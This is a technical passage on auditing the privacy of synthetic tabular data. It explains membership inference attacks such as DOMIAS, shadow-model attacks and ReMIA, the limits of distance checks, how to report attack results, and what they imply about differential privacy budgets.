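A synthetic row therefore raises the score most when it is close to x and in a region where there are few real people. For example, with 1,999 reference records, a synthetic row at which K is 5 adds about 0.12 to the score if the population density there is 0.02, but only about 0.006 if the density is 0.4. DOMIAS measures a similar ratio, but only at x.

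The best choice of k depends on how closely the generator copies. In Ward and colleagues' simulation with noisy copies, k = 1 caught about 40% of members without a false alarm when the copies were nearly exact. Setting k to 10 did worse because the other nine rows had nothing to do with the target. With more noise, k = 10 did better because the evidence was spread across several loose copies. With very heavy noise, every attack they tested did no better than guessing.

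The evidence on how Gen-LRA compares with other attacks is mixed, even though the same research group ran all three of the large benchmarks. In the paper that proposed it, Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of 1,525 synthetic datasets, compared with 16.0% for the next attack. In *Synth-MIA*, its share was 25.4%. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight single attacks on 2,565 combinations of generator, dataset and random seed, and Gen-LRA came fifth by average AUC rank. The benchmarks used different mixes of generators and datasets, so a ranking from any of them is weak evidence of which attack will do best on a publisher's own table. Gen-LRA takes half a minute and is worth running, but alongside other attacks.

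### How a shadow-model attack works

Scassola and colleagues ran a strong version of the shadow-model attack, which needs model-known access, in these steps:

1. Choose one target record.
2. Draw 1,000 training sets of 1,000 records each from separate real data. In half of them, replace a random record with the target.
3. Train a generator on each set and sample a synthetic dataset from it.
4. Summarise each synthetic dataset by counting the rows that match the target on various subsets of columns, such as age and district, or district, stage and sex.
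5. Train a random forest to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training set.
6. Train another 200 generators on new sets, half of them with the target, and compute the attack's AUC on their outputs.

The main versions differ in the summary used in step 4. Stadler and colleagues used column statistics, correlations and histograms. TAPAS introduced the counts, which focus on the target's own values. Meeus and co-workers then showed that the attack succeeds much more often when the target is an outlier.

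This is the single-target version of the membership game, so its AUC measures one person's risk, while the DOMIAS AUC covers many people. Testing a second person requires starting again at step 1.

The attack's computing time depends mostly on the generator. CTGAN took up to 17 seconds to run on 1,000 records, so 1,200 runs would take less than six hours. PATE-GAN took up to eight minutes, so the same number of runs would take up to about a week. The attack also used 20 to 75 times as many real records as each generator trained on. Shadow-model attacks took about 865 of the 882 computing hours behind Scassola and colleagues' results.

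In return, the attack can discover leaks that nobody thought to look for. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) examined the record that was easiest to attack in its experiments on older generators. It belonged to the only person in the Adult census table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced when it had trained on the record, and in none when it had not. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94. A nearest-neighbour attack would have little chance of finding this leak, because one column out of 15 has little effect on a distance, and the synthetic rows with that country were not the closest to the target.

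### Why a distance check cannot replace an attack

Shadow-model attacks take a lot of computation, which is one reason companies and researchers often rely on distance to closest record (DCR). In the usual pass-or-fail version, the synthetic data pass if the 5th percentile of their distances to the closest training record is at least as large as the 5th percentile for holdout records.

Yao and colleagues tested whether synthetic data that pass the check are safe. They ran three generators on each of three public tables: one that samples each column independently, a Bayesian network called BayNet, and CTGAN. For each pairing of generator and table, they picked 100 outliers, and for each outlier they trained 1,000 generators to build the attack and 1,000 to evaluate it. They also applied a stricter check that counted exact matches and compared nearest and second-nearest distances.

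In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both checks. BayNet on UK census data had the highest failure rate, with 12% of datasets failing the stricter check and 1.1% failing DCR alone. Yet in most combinations the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the outliers, and above 0.8 for some. On the census data, the attack did just as well on the datasets that passed as on the full set, so passing didn't indicate that a dataset was less vulnerable.

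Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on the Adult table to see whether a distance check on the whole dataset missed more than a few outliers, who are easier to attack than most people. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic dataset had passed the check. With 1,000 evaluation generators per record, chance moves an AUC by only about 0.02, so it does not explain these results. Passing a distance check is therefore poor evidence of privacy. However, the attacker in this test knew the generator, so the result does not mean that anyone with the synthetic data could find these people.

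### Attacks on diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic rows, often take too long to train for an attacker to build a separate set of shadow models for each target record. In the MIDST contest, attackers instead trained a few dozen shadow models once and used them to learn features that distinguish members in general, so a single attack could score every record.

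Shafieinejad and colleagues received more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. The contest's "black-box" tracks correspond to model-known access here. These are the shares of members that the best entries caught at a 10% false-positive rate:

| Attacker's access | Data | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box | Linked tables | 35% | None |
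| Model-known | Single table | 25% | 22% |
| Model-known | Linked tables | 23% | 20% |

One team won all four tracks. It started with an attack on image models, which did poorly on tables until the team changed how the attack chose the noise. The final version adds different amounts of noise to a record, measures the model's error in removing it each time, and passes these errors to a small neural network trained on the shadow models. In the white-box track for linked tables, no other team did significantly better than guessing.

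The contest results partly reflect where the contestants put their effort. All test records came from the same transactions table, so the organisers expected attacks on linked tables to do at least as well as attacks on a single table. The linked-table attacks did worse, most clearly with white-box access. Of the two single-table generators, contestants attacked TabDDPM far more than TabSyn. The few who tried both did better against TabDDPM, but the organisers could not say whether TabSyn leaks less or there are just fewer good attacks against it. A low score against a new type of generator could likewise mean either.

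Yao and colleagues later ran the winning attacks on ten TabDDPM models and ten models of ClavaDDPM, a generator for linked tables, using 20 shadow datasets for the attack. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR check. Without access to the model, the attack identified more than 5% of members with no false positives on most datasets, and more than 10% on some. White-box access raised this to more than 20% on all ten TabDDPM datasets and on over half of the ClavaDDPM ones. Each test had only 200 non-members, so the actual false-positive rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

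A publisher always has white-box access to its own generator. If it plans to release the trained model as well as the data, it should run a white-box attack. If it releases only the data, a white-box score will probably overstate what an attacker with only the data can do.

### ReMIA

ReMIA, which Scassola and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs only two generators. A hospital with 20,000 patients could run it as follows:

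1. Split the table at random into three equal parts, A, B and C, of about 6,667 patients each.
2. Train one generator on A and C together, and a second on B and C together.
3. Sample a synthetic dataset from each generator.
4. Train a classifier to tell which of the two synthetic datasets a row came from. Continue until its AUC on these rows reaches 99%.
5. Give the classifier the real records in A and B, and use its output to judge which generator trained on each one. The AUC of these judgements is the ReMIA score.

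The classifier is meant to overfit. The two synthetic datasets should be almost identical apart from chance differences, and some of those differences are traces of the patients in A or B. If the generators left no such traces, what the classifier learned doesn't help on the real records, and the score stays near 0.5.

In this example, each generator trains on 13,333 patients, or two-thirds of the table. The hospital can also omit the shared part C and train each generator on 10,000. ReMIA is close to a classifier attack that uses the second synthetic dataset as the reference data, so it needs no separate reference records.

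ReMIA's attacker has two synthetic datasets and knows that each record belongs to exactly one of the two training sets. No real attacker is in this position. An insurer, for example, would have one synthetic dataset and an applicant who may not be in its training set. Scassola and colleagues accept this loss of realism to reduce computation. A ReMIA score of 0.60 is evidence of a leak, but it doesn't estimate how often an insurer would be right.

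| Method | Generators trained | Extra real data, as a multiple of the training set | Time excluding generator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 1 | Under 0.2 seconds |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 | 3 to 4 seconds |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 8 to 23 seconds |
| Shadow-model attack on one record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes |

All three ReMIA authors work at Aindo, an Italian company that sells synthetic data software, and their tests included Aindo's own generator. Independent tests would be useful because a vendor benefits from a privacy measure that takes little compute to run on its products. The paper does report, however, that ReMIA is much less sensitive than the shadow-model attack on an outlier. That attack's AUC was 16 percentage points higher on average.

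### What the correlations between attacks mean

Scassola and colleagues also compared how the methods rank combinations of dataset and generator. ReMIA and DOMIAS had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation between DOMIAS and the shadow-model attack on an outlier was only 0.12.

The first figure is evidence that ReMIA can stand in for DOMIAS when a publisher has too few records for a reference set. The second compares methods that differ in whom they target as well as in how they work. DOMIAS averages over many records, while the shadow-model attack tests a single unusual one, so the figure does not by itself show that DOMIAS misses what a stronger attack finds. When Scassola and colleagues aimed the same shadow-model attack at a typical record, its correlation with DOMIAS was 0.70. The attack's results on the typical record and on the outlier had a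 correlation of 0.00, so changing the target alone was enough to remove the agreement.

The 0.12 also combines three datasets with very different results. When calculated for each dataset from the published averages for seven generators, the rank correlation between DOMIAS and the outlier attack is about 0.99 on the Adult table, 0.86 on UK census data and −0.7 on California Housing. On the first two, both attacks put the generators in nearly the same order of risk. On California Housing, the outlier attack had an AUC above 0.8 against six of the seven generators, while DOMIAS had an AUC below 0.6 against all but one.

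Seven generators and one kind of outlier per dataset are too few to predict which pattern a new table will follow. The figures do show that average risk can look low even when one person faces a serious risk. They are not evidence that DOMIAS measures average risk poorly or would rank a publisher's generators wrongly.

### Which attacker to assume

Ward and colleagues favor no-box attacks, which use only a generator's output and so can be applied to every generator in the same way. They argue that leakage depends on what the attacker knows, so if the publisher keeps the generator secret, a shadow-model score measures what would have leaked if it had been disclosed. They also say that training a large modern generator hundreds of times for a shadow-model attack is impractical. They accept that checking a differential privacy guarantee requires the strongest attacks available, even unrealistic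 ones.

Good practical reasons support the opposing view of Houssiau and colleagues, that safety should not depend on hiding the method. Most publishers choose from a small number of well-known generators, so an attacker can try several. The synthetic data may also reveal the method. As described earlier, Andrey and colleagues recovered the internal structure of the MST generator from its output in every trial. A job advertisement or a conference talk could reveal the generator years after the release, when the publisher can no longer withdraw copies of the data. Researchers who use the data may also need to know how the publisher generated it.

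Both sides can cite the work of Golob and co-workers, who found substantial leakage once an attacker knew which generator had produced the data, even when that generator was differentially private. Ward and colleagues refer to this work and conclude that publishers should disclose as little as possible. But the finding also means that a publisher relying on secrecy risks substantial leakage if an attacker learns which generator it used.

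For a sensitive release, it is better to assume that the attacker knows the type of generator. Keeping the type secret may reduce the risk, but the publisher cannot tell how long it will stay secret. The publisher can run the no-box attacks on every candidate generator, then run a shadow-model attack on the generator it intends to use, targeting a few vulnerable records. If that generator takes hours to train, a smaller attack with 20 or 30 shared shadow models is a reasonable compromise. The no-box attacks alone may be enough when membership reveals little.

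### Running several attacks and reporting the strongest

*Synth-MIA* implements 13 attacks. Ward and colleagues recommend running a broad set of them and reporting the highest result, because a real attacker could use any of them. The user supplies the training, holdout, synthetic and reference data, and the library prepares the columns, runs the attacks and computes the AUC and other measures. A full run took about three minutes on average and ten at most, and Gen-LRA took most of that time. The library has no shadow-model or white-box attacks, so the highest result covers only no-box attackers.

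The ensemble study supports running many attacks. DPI was the best single attack more often than any other, but it ranked first by AUC in only 16.2% of the 2,565 test cases. In synthetic data from TabSyn, Ward and colleagues found that pairs of attacks often disagreed on 20% to 40% of the records. One attack may therefore easily identify a person whom another misses.

An ensemble combines the attacks' scores for each record instead of choosing one attack. Ward and colleagues tried a plain average, a weighted average and a majority vote. Among eleven methods, the majority vote had an average AUC rank of 3.7, while DPI, the best single attack, had 5.5. The weighted average also had 3.7, but its weights came from how often each attack had won in the same benchmark, which gives it an unfair advantage. The ensembles were seldom the best method on a given dataset, but they were reliably good, which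 matters more to an attacker who can't check whether their guesses are right.

Ensembles improved once they had about seven attacks and gained little beyond eleven. Variety mattered more than individual strength. For example, the nearest-neighbour attack contributed more to the ensembles' AUC than DPI did. In the MIDST contest, the runner-up in the single-table track without access to the trained model also used an ensemble, which combined DOMIAS with a shadow-model attack and several distances. It caught 22% of members, close to the winner's 25%. A publisher that averages scores should first convert each attack's scores to ranks, since a density ratio in the thousands would otherwise outweigh a distance between 0 and 1. The publisher can then add the ensemble to the attacks over which it takes the maximum.

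Reporting the maximum introduces a selection bias, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose a generator leaks nothing and the test uses 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The AUC of one attack will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.013. If the errors of 13 attacks are independent, the highest AUC will average 0.52. A table of 1,000 rows, divided as in *Synth-MIA*, leaves 800 members and 100 non-members, and the highest AUC then averages 0.55 even with no leak. Attacks that use similar signals have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller.

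These figures are large compared with the results publishers have to interpret. In *Synth-MIA*, the average AUC of the best attack ranged from 0.54 to 0.59 across generators, and some of that excess over 0.5 may be selection bias. The bias could also explain part of the study's finding that smaller tables leak more, because tests on smaller tables are noisier. Trying more settings adds to the bias just as trying more attacks does. Ward and colleagues note that an auditor can try every value of k in Gen-LRA with almost no extra computation and report the best result, but each extra value is another chance for noise to raise the reported score.

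One remedy is to split the test records in half, choose the attack that performs best on the first half and report its AUC on the second. This removes the bias but leaves fewer records for the final estimate. Scassola and colleagues suggest using labelled records in a similar way to choose when to stop training ReMIA's classifier.

A publisher with few records can shuffle the membership labels instead. It keeps every attack's scores, randomly reassigns which records count as members, recomputes all the AUCs and notes the highest. Repeating this 1,000 times takes little computing because no attack has to run again, and it accounts for the correlation between attacks. The method requires a random split between members and non-members, and if people have several records each, the shuffle must keep each person's records together. Suppose the highest AUC with the real labels is 0.54. If 300 of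 the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.54 or more, the attacks give no good evidence of a leak, but if only two do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

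## How to report the result so that it can be interpreted

An attack gives each test record a score, and the publisher has to reduce these scores to one or two numbers. AUC is the best single number for comparing datasets, because it needs no cut-off and doesn't depend on how many of the test records are members. But an attack can have a low AUC and still identify a few members with near certainty, so the publisher should also report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Both figures should come with an uncertainty interval and a description of the attack.

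| Number | Question it answers | Depends on the share of members in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often does a random member outscore a random non-member? | No |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is the attacker right when half the candidates are members? | No |
| Membership advantage | How much more often does the attacker flag members than non-members? | No |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | What share of members can the attacker name while wrongly naming one non-member in 100? | No |
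| Precision among the top scores | How many of the people named are members? | Yes |
| F1 | How well does the attacker do on precision and on the share of members caught, combined? | Yes |

Membership advantage is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so either can be calculated from the other. A balanced accuracy of 55% is an advantage of 0.10.

### What an AUC of 0.55 amounts to

An AUC is easier to interpret when compared with the AUC for a release with a known leak. Suppose no two people have identical records, and a publisher copies a share p of its training rows into the release and fills the rest of the release with new draws from the population. The best possible attack checks whether each target record appears in the release and gives a high score to those that do.

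Now draw one member and one non-member at random. With probability p the member's row is in the release, and the member wins. Otherwise nothing separates the two, and the member wins half the time. So

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

Publishing one in ten training rows verbatim, and revealing nothing about the rest, would give an AUC of 0.55. Publishing one in fifty would give 0.51, and one in five would give 0.60.

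A generator that raises every member's score slightly can have the same AUC of 0.55 without causing the same harm. The second column below assumes that non-members' scores follow a normal distribution and that members' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.18 standard deviations.

| | One row in ten copied | Small shift for every member |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 55% | 53.5% |
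| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| Precision at that cut-off, if half are members | 92% | 61% |

Unlike the AUC, the true-positive rate distinguishes the first case, where an attacker can identify a tenth of the training set without a mistake, from the second, where the attacker can identify hardly anyone with confidence.

The known-leak scale can also be used to check other people's grading schemes. Steier and colleagues describe a scheme that rates synthetic data "Excellent" when an attack's precision and accuracy are both below 0.5, and "Poor" when both reach 0.8. A release that copies half its training rows allows an accuracy of only 75%, so it would not receive the lowest grade. A useless attack scores about 0.5 on a balanced test, so chance determines whether it falls below the "Excellent" threshold.

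### Testing the measures on known leaks

Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, used such releases to test privacy measures on the Adult table, Texas hospital discharges and the 1940 US census. For each table, they built a release from real records outside the training set, then added the training rows a fifth at a time until the release contained all of them. They rescaled every measure so that 0 meant no detected risk and 1 meant the maximum.

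Most measures rose as the leak grew. When every training row was published, the share of exact matches and the DCR measure reached 1.0 on all three tables. DOMIAS reached only 0.54 on Adult, 0.32 on the census and 0.03 on the Texas data. Its scores without a leak were close to zero, so the scale is presumably twice the AUC minus one, which would make the three AUCs about 0.77, 0.66 and 0.52. On the Texas data, the attack therefore did little better than guessing, even though the release contained the whole training set.

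Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest that the density estimator was too simple to detect local peaks, or that members and non-members lay in the same dense regions. They write that a low score from such overlap is interpreted as strong privacy protection. That interpretation is wrong here, because anyone could have found a training record by searching the release for it. When Scassola and colleagues ran a similar test on Adult with 1,000 training rows, DOMIAS followed (1 + p)/2 closely, so the weak results probably come from the implementation and the data, not the density ratio itself.

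A publisher can check its own attack program in the same way. The publisher takes 2,000 training rows, puts 200 of them into a mock release with 1,800 real records that have no other role in the test, and runs the attack on the 2,000 rows and a holdout. The AUC should be near 0.55. If it is 0.51, the program is missing known leaks, and a low score on the real release is weak evidence of privacy.

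Passing this check shows only that a measure detects copies. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that distance measures may be preferable because they are stable and need little computation, but these measures detect verbatim copying better than any other kind of leak. Yao and colleagues attacked synthetic datasets that had passed a distance check, and the datasets still exposed some of the people in the training data.

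### Why the false-positive rate should be low

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use two imaginary attacks to argue against accuracy and AUC. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first is a serious breach for the users it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

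They also found a real attack that had respectable accuracy but could not reliably identify members. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and guessed that the pictures with the lowest prediction error were members. The balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, the guess was right only 48% of the time. The attack was much better at recognising non-members, since all of the 1% with the highest error were outside the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

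These were attacks on a classifier, but the argument is about averages, so it applies equally to synthetic data. An insurer gains little from learning that an applicant was not in a cancer table. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) shows that advantage and precision can diverge widely within one attack. Making the cut-off much stricter lowered the advantage from 22% to 1.2% and raised the precision from 59% to 93%.

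Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less, along with the full curve of true positives against false positives on a logarithmic scale. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, treats the ordinary AUC as supplementary to the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the curve where false positives are rare. Most data publishers have too few holdout records for a limit of 0.1%. With 500 non-members, that limit would allow half a false positive, while a limit of 1% would allow five.

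### From a test score to a named person

Precision depends on what proportion of the attacker's candidates are members. Suppose an attack detects 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 60 members and 10 non-members, so 86% of the people it flags are members. If the attacker instead has 100,000 candidates, of whom 100 are members, the attack flags 6 members and 999 non-members, and only 0.6% of the people it flags are members.

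The general rule uses odds, meaning members divided by non-members:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

| Share of candidates who are members | Probability that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |

The high-precision results for DOMIAS need the same adjustment. On the heart-failure table, van Breugel and colleagues flagged the fifth of test records with the highest scores. On average over eight runs, 86.2% of the flagged records were members, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The best of the earlier attacks, a version of GAN-Leaks, reached 74.9%, and a LOGAN attack without reference data reached 51.0%. Half the test records were members, so DOMIAS flagged about 34% of members and 5.5% of non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, about 6% of the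 records flagged at those rates would be members.

It is not always safe to assume a low base rate. An attacker who knows that certain people were treated at the hospital in the right year starts with a short list, and perhaps half the people on it are members. The publisher cannot know which list an attacker has, so it should report the true-positive and false-positive rates and let readers apply their own base rate.

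*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* points out that the usual test draws members and non-members from the same population. For a cancer table, that means cancer patients inside and outside the training set, so the simulated attacker already knows the diagnosis. In the insurer example, however, the applicant comes from the general public. The paper reports a simulation of this difference, using a training set of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. The attacker's targets came either from the 2,172 young people with HIV in the city or from all 322,835 young people there. Precision was much lower in the second case, where only about one person in 320 was a member.

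A false-positive rate measured on other cancer patients may also be wrong for healthy applicants, whose records may look nothing like the synthetic ones. If the publisher fears an attack on the general public, it needs non-members from the general public as well.

### The F1 measure in health data

Many evaluations of synthetic health data report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true-positive rate). *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Fang, 2022) examined the usual version of this evaluation, in which the attacker calls a record a member if some synthetic record differs from it in at most a set number of columns, five in the paper's experiments. In most earlier studies, half the test records were members.

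F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. If a real table holds n people from a population of N, an attacker who samples targets from that population should expect a share n/N of them to be members. El Emam and colleagues argue that the test should use the same share. They treated four large datasets as whole populations, simulated attacks on samples from them, and compared the results with the publisher's estimate. The estimate was close to the simulated result when the test used n/N (in one case, an F1 of 0.148 compared with 0.146), but it could be far off when half the test records were members.

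They then subtract what an attacker could achieve without the synthetic data. Naming everybody a member gives a recall of 1 and a precision of n/N, so the baseline and the corrected score are

F_naive = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

M = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

They suggest accepting an M of up to 0.2, a figure taken from earlier work. Seven synthetic cancer-trial datasets scored between −1.42 and 0.05. The lowest score came from a trial with 773 patients from an assumed population of 1,310. Guessing that everyone in that population was in the trial gives an F1 of 0.74, while the matching attack scored only about 0.38. A sensible attacker would guess everyone, so a negative M is best read as zero.

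M can miss a serious leak. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the records of 1,000 patients from a population of 10,000, and the generator copies 100 of those records verbatim. An attacker who names exactly those 100 patients has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. The baseline of naming everybody has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1, so M is zero. In a larger population the baseline shrinks and M rises, but never above 0.18. A generator that publishes one training row in ten verbatim would therefore pass the 0.2 limit at any population size.

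The population size is also partly a matter of choice. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* used the 1,365,135 people living with colorectal cancer in the United States as the population for its colon cancer data. When the size is uncertain, El Emam and colleagues recommend a low figure because they say this overstates the risk. In the copying example, a low figure understates it, since M is 0 for a population of 10,000 and 0.17 for one of 100,000.

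The thirteen experts behind the consensus framework agreed that F1 needs a comparison with guessing. They did not endorse 0.2 as a reference value, partly because there was little evidence for it. A health-data publisher that has to report M for comparison with earlier studies should also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives.

### What the score implies about ε

Differential privacy limits an attacker's success rates directly. Fix one person's record, and let S be the set of synthetic datasets that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the person was in the training data, the probability of S is the true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy then gives

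TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same argument for the answer "non-member" gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Set δ to zero and add the two lines. The left side becomes TPR + 1 − FPR, which is twice the balanced accuracy B, and the right side becomes e^ε · (2 − 2B). Solving for B gives

B ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The AUC has the same upper limit.

| ε | Highest balanced accuracy or AUC | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
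|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | Over 99.99% |

An ε of 10 by itself therefore rules out almost no level of attack success, though actual attacks may fall far short of the theoretical limit. Scassola and colleagues ran their shadow-model attack on an outlier in the Adult table against PrivBayes, a differentially private generator. The attack's average AUC was 0.51 at an ε of 10 and 0.80 at an ε of 1,000.

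A publisher can also use the inequality in reverse, to estimate ε from an attack:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack that catches 6% of members at a 1% false positive rate implies an ε of at least 1.8 when δ is negligible. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, this result would be evidence of a fault in the generator or its privacy calculation, unless sampling error could explain it. The balanced accuracy at the same cut-off is only 52.5%, which implies an ε of at least 0.1, so reporting only the accuracy would leave out most of the evidence.

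The result is only a lower bound on ε because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible attack and every pair of datasets that differ by one record. An attack tests one decision rule on the data at hand, and a better rule might give a larger ratio. An attack result therefore cannot confirm that ε is as small as promised.

The derivation applies to the single-target game, where the other training records are the same in every round. DOMIAS instead computes a pooled score over many people from one trained generator. If the split is random, a version of the inequality still holds for rates averaged over many splits and trainings, but averaging dilutes the results for the few people at greatest risk and usually gives a weaker bound. With a single training run, every record's score depends on the same synthetic dataset, so a calculation that treats the scores as independent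 may overstate the bound. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) that one run can still give a valid bound if the auditor includes or leaves out many records independently at random and the calculation accounts for the dependence between their scores.

The limits above also depend on how ε is defined. Many definitions limit the effect of adding or removing one record, but a test with a training set of fixed size replaces the target's record with someone else's. This is one removal and one addition, so under these definitions ε becomes 2ε in the limits.

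Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, offer a good model for reporting such estimates, although they audit synthetic text. They insert 3,000 artificial records into the training data and keep 3,000 similar ones out. They then fine-tune a second language model on the synthetic text and check whether it assigns higher probability to the inserted records. Their main measure is

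μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A μ of 0.18 is the small shift in the earlier table, and catching 6% of members at 1% false positives gives 0.77. Mitchell and colleagues take the largest μ over all cut-offs that leave at least 30 records on each side, since rates based on a handful of records are mostly noise. They give a 95% interval for it and also report the true-positive rates at 1% and 10% false positives.

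### How far chance can move the score

Even a useless attack rarely scores exactly 0.5. With m members and n non-members, the standard deviation of its AUC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

| Members and non-members | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 500 of each | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
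| 5,000 of each | 0.006 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

With 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC of 0.53 is well within the range of chance, yet on the known-leak scale it matches 6% of training rows published verbatim. Telling these two cases apart requires more than the AUC, such as a search for exact copies. If 6% of the training rows had been published verbatim, the search would find about 30 of the 500 members in the release and no non-members. The range of chance is even wider for tests on small groups.

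The true-positive rate at 1% false positives has its own sampling error. A cut-off that five of 500 non-members exceed could have a real false-positive rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. A publisher with so few non-members can also report the true-positive rate at 5% or 10% false positives. It can put an interval around either measure by drawing people from the test set at random with replacement, recomputing the measure, and repeating this at least a thousand times.

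That interval describes one trained generator. Training and sampling both start from random values, so a second run on the same table may copy different people or overfit more. Scassola and colleagues repeated their tests with four random seeds, which changed the data split, the training and the sampling. For the generator SynthPop on the Adult table, DOMIAS had a mean AUC of 0.595 (standard deviation 0.025), and the attack on an outlier averaged 0.79 (standard deviation 0.047). A single run could easily make SynthPop look better or worse than its average by several hundredths.

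The consensus framework recommends reporting results for individual synthetic datasets, along with the average and variation across several datasets from the same model. It suggests ten datasets, by analogy with research on the usefulness of synthetic data. Sampling ten datasets from one trained model does not show how much results vary between training runs, so a publisher who wants to describe the generator should retrain it, preferably with a new split each time.

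Suppose five such runs give AUCs of 0.53, 0.56, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.54. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five and multiplying by 2.78, the usual factor for a 95% interval from five results, gives a margin of 0.025, so the interval is 0.525 to 0.575. The interval is slightly too narrow because all five splits come from one table. The mean describes the generator rather than any particular file, so before a release the publisher also needs the score of the exact dataset it plans to publish.

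### A model reporting line

The report should also state which columns the attacker knows. The consensus framework paper reports matching attacks on ten health datasets with every combination of 20 columns. On average, F1 fell as the attacker matched on more columns, and even the best result dropped sharply when the attacker used all 20. A synthetic record that agrees with a real one on six columns will often differ somewhere in the other fourteen. Matching on every column is therefore not necessarily the worst case.

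A hospital with 20,000 patients could report its result like this, with invented figures:

> We used the DOMIAS attack with kernel densities, which we chose from seven attacks using a separate half of the test records. The attacker had the synthetic data and 2,000 reference records and knew all 15 columns, but did not know the generator. We trained the generator on 16,000 records and produced 16,000 synthetic records. We scored 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, split by patient, and repeated the training for a total of five runs, each with a new split. The mean AUC was 0.55 (95% interval 0.525 to 0.575), and the true-positive rate was 6% at 1% false positives (95% interval 4% to 8%). The dataset for release had an AUC of 0.54 (95% interval 0.515 to 0.565). In a check on a known 10% leak, the AUC was 0.55.

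## How to compare generators on privacy and usefulness

A publisher can compare generators by training them all on the same records, running the same attacks on each output and plotting attack success against a measure of usefulness. It can then discard any generator that another beats on both measures and choose among the rest according to how much risk it will tolerate. Published comparisons are a fair guide to usefulness but a much poorer one to leakage, because the ranking of generators by leakage changes a good deal from one table to the next.

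### The procedure

1. Choose the candidates, including at least one simple method, such as adding random noise to the real records.
2. Set a limit on attack success before seeing any results.
3. Split the real records into training, holdout and reference parts, and train every candidate on the same training part.
4. Draw a release of the same size from each candidate.
5. Run the same attacks on every release.
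6. Measure the usefulness of every release on the holdout data.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on at least four more splits, and average the results.
8. Plot usefulness against attack success, and pick the most useful candidate within the limit.

The training and release sizes used in the comparison should match those planned for the actual release, because both affect the score. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, Ward and colleagues found that attacks tended to be less successful on larger training sets (a correlation of −0.24). *When Tables Leak*, also by Ward and colleagues, varied the release size for RealTabFormer, which fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 to write table rows. The AUC of its string attack rose by up to 0.2 when the release grew from one to ten times the size of the training table.

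Using the same splits for every candidate makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose generator A has AUCs of 0.53, 0.56, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.54 on five splits, and generator B has 0.55, 0.57, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.56. The 95% intervals for their mean AUCs, 0.525 to 0.575 and 0.547 to 0.593, overlap. But B scores higher on every split, by 0.02 on average, and the 95% interval for that difference is 0.011 to 0.029, so B probably leaks more on this table.

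### Measuring usefulness

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the distribution of the real data. Van Breugel and colleagues measured it with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the synthetic records would have to move to coincide with real ones. For n synthetic records s and n real records r,

W = min over all pairings π of (1/n) Σ ‖s_i − r_π(i)‖

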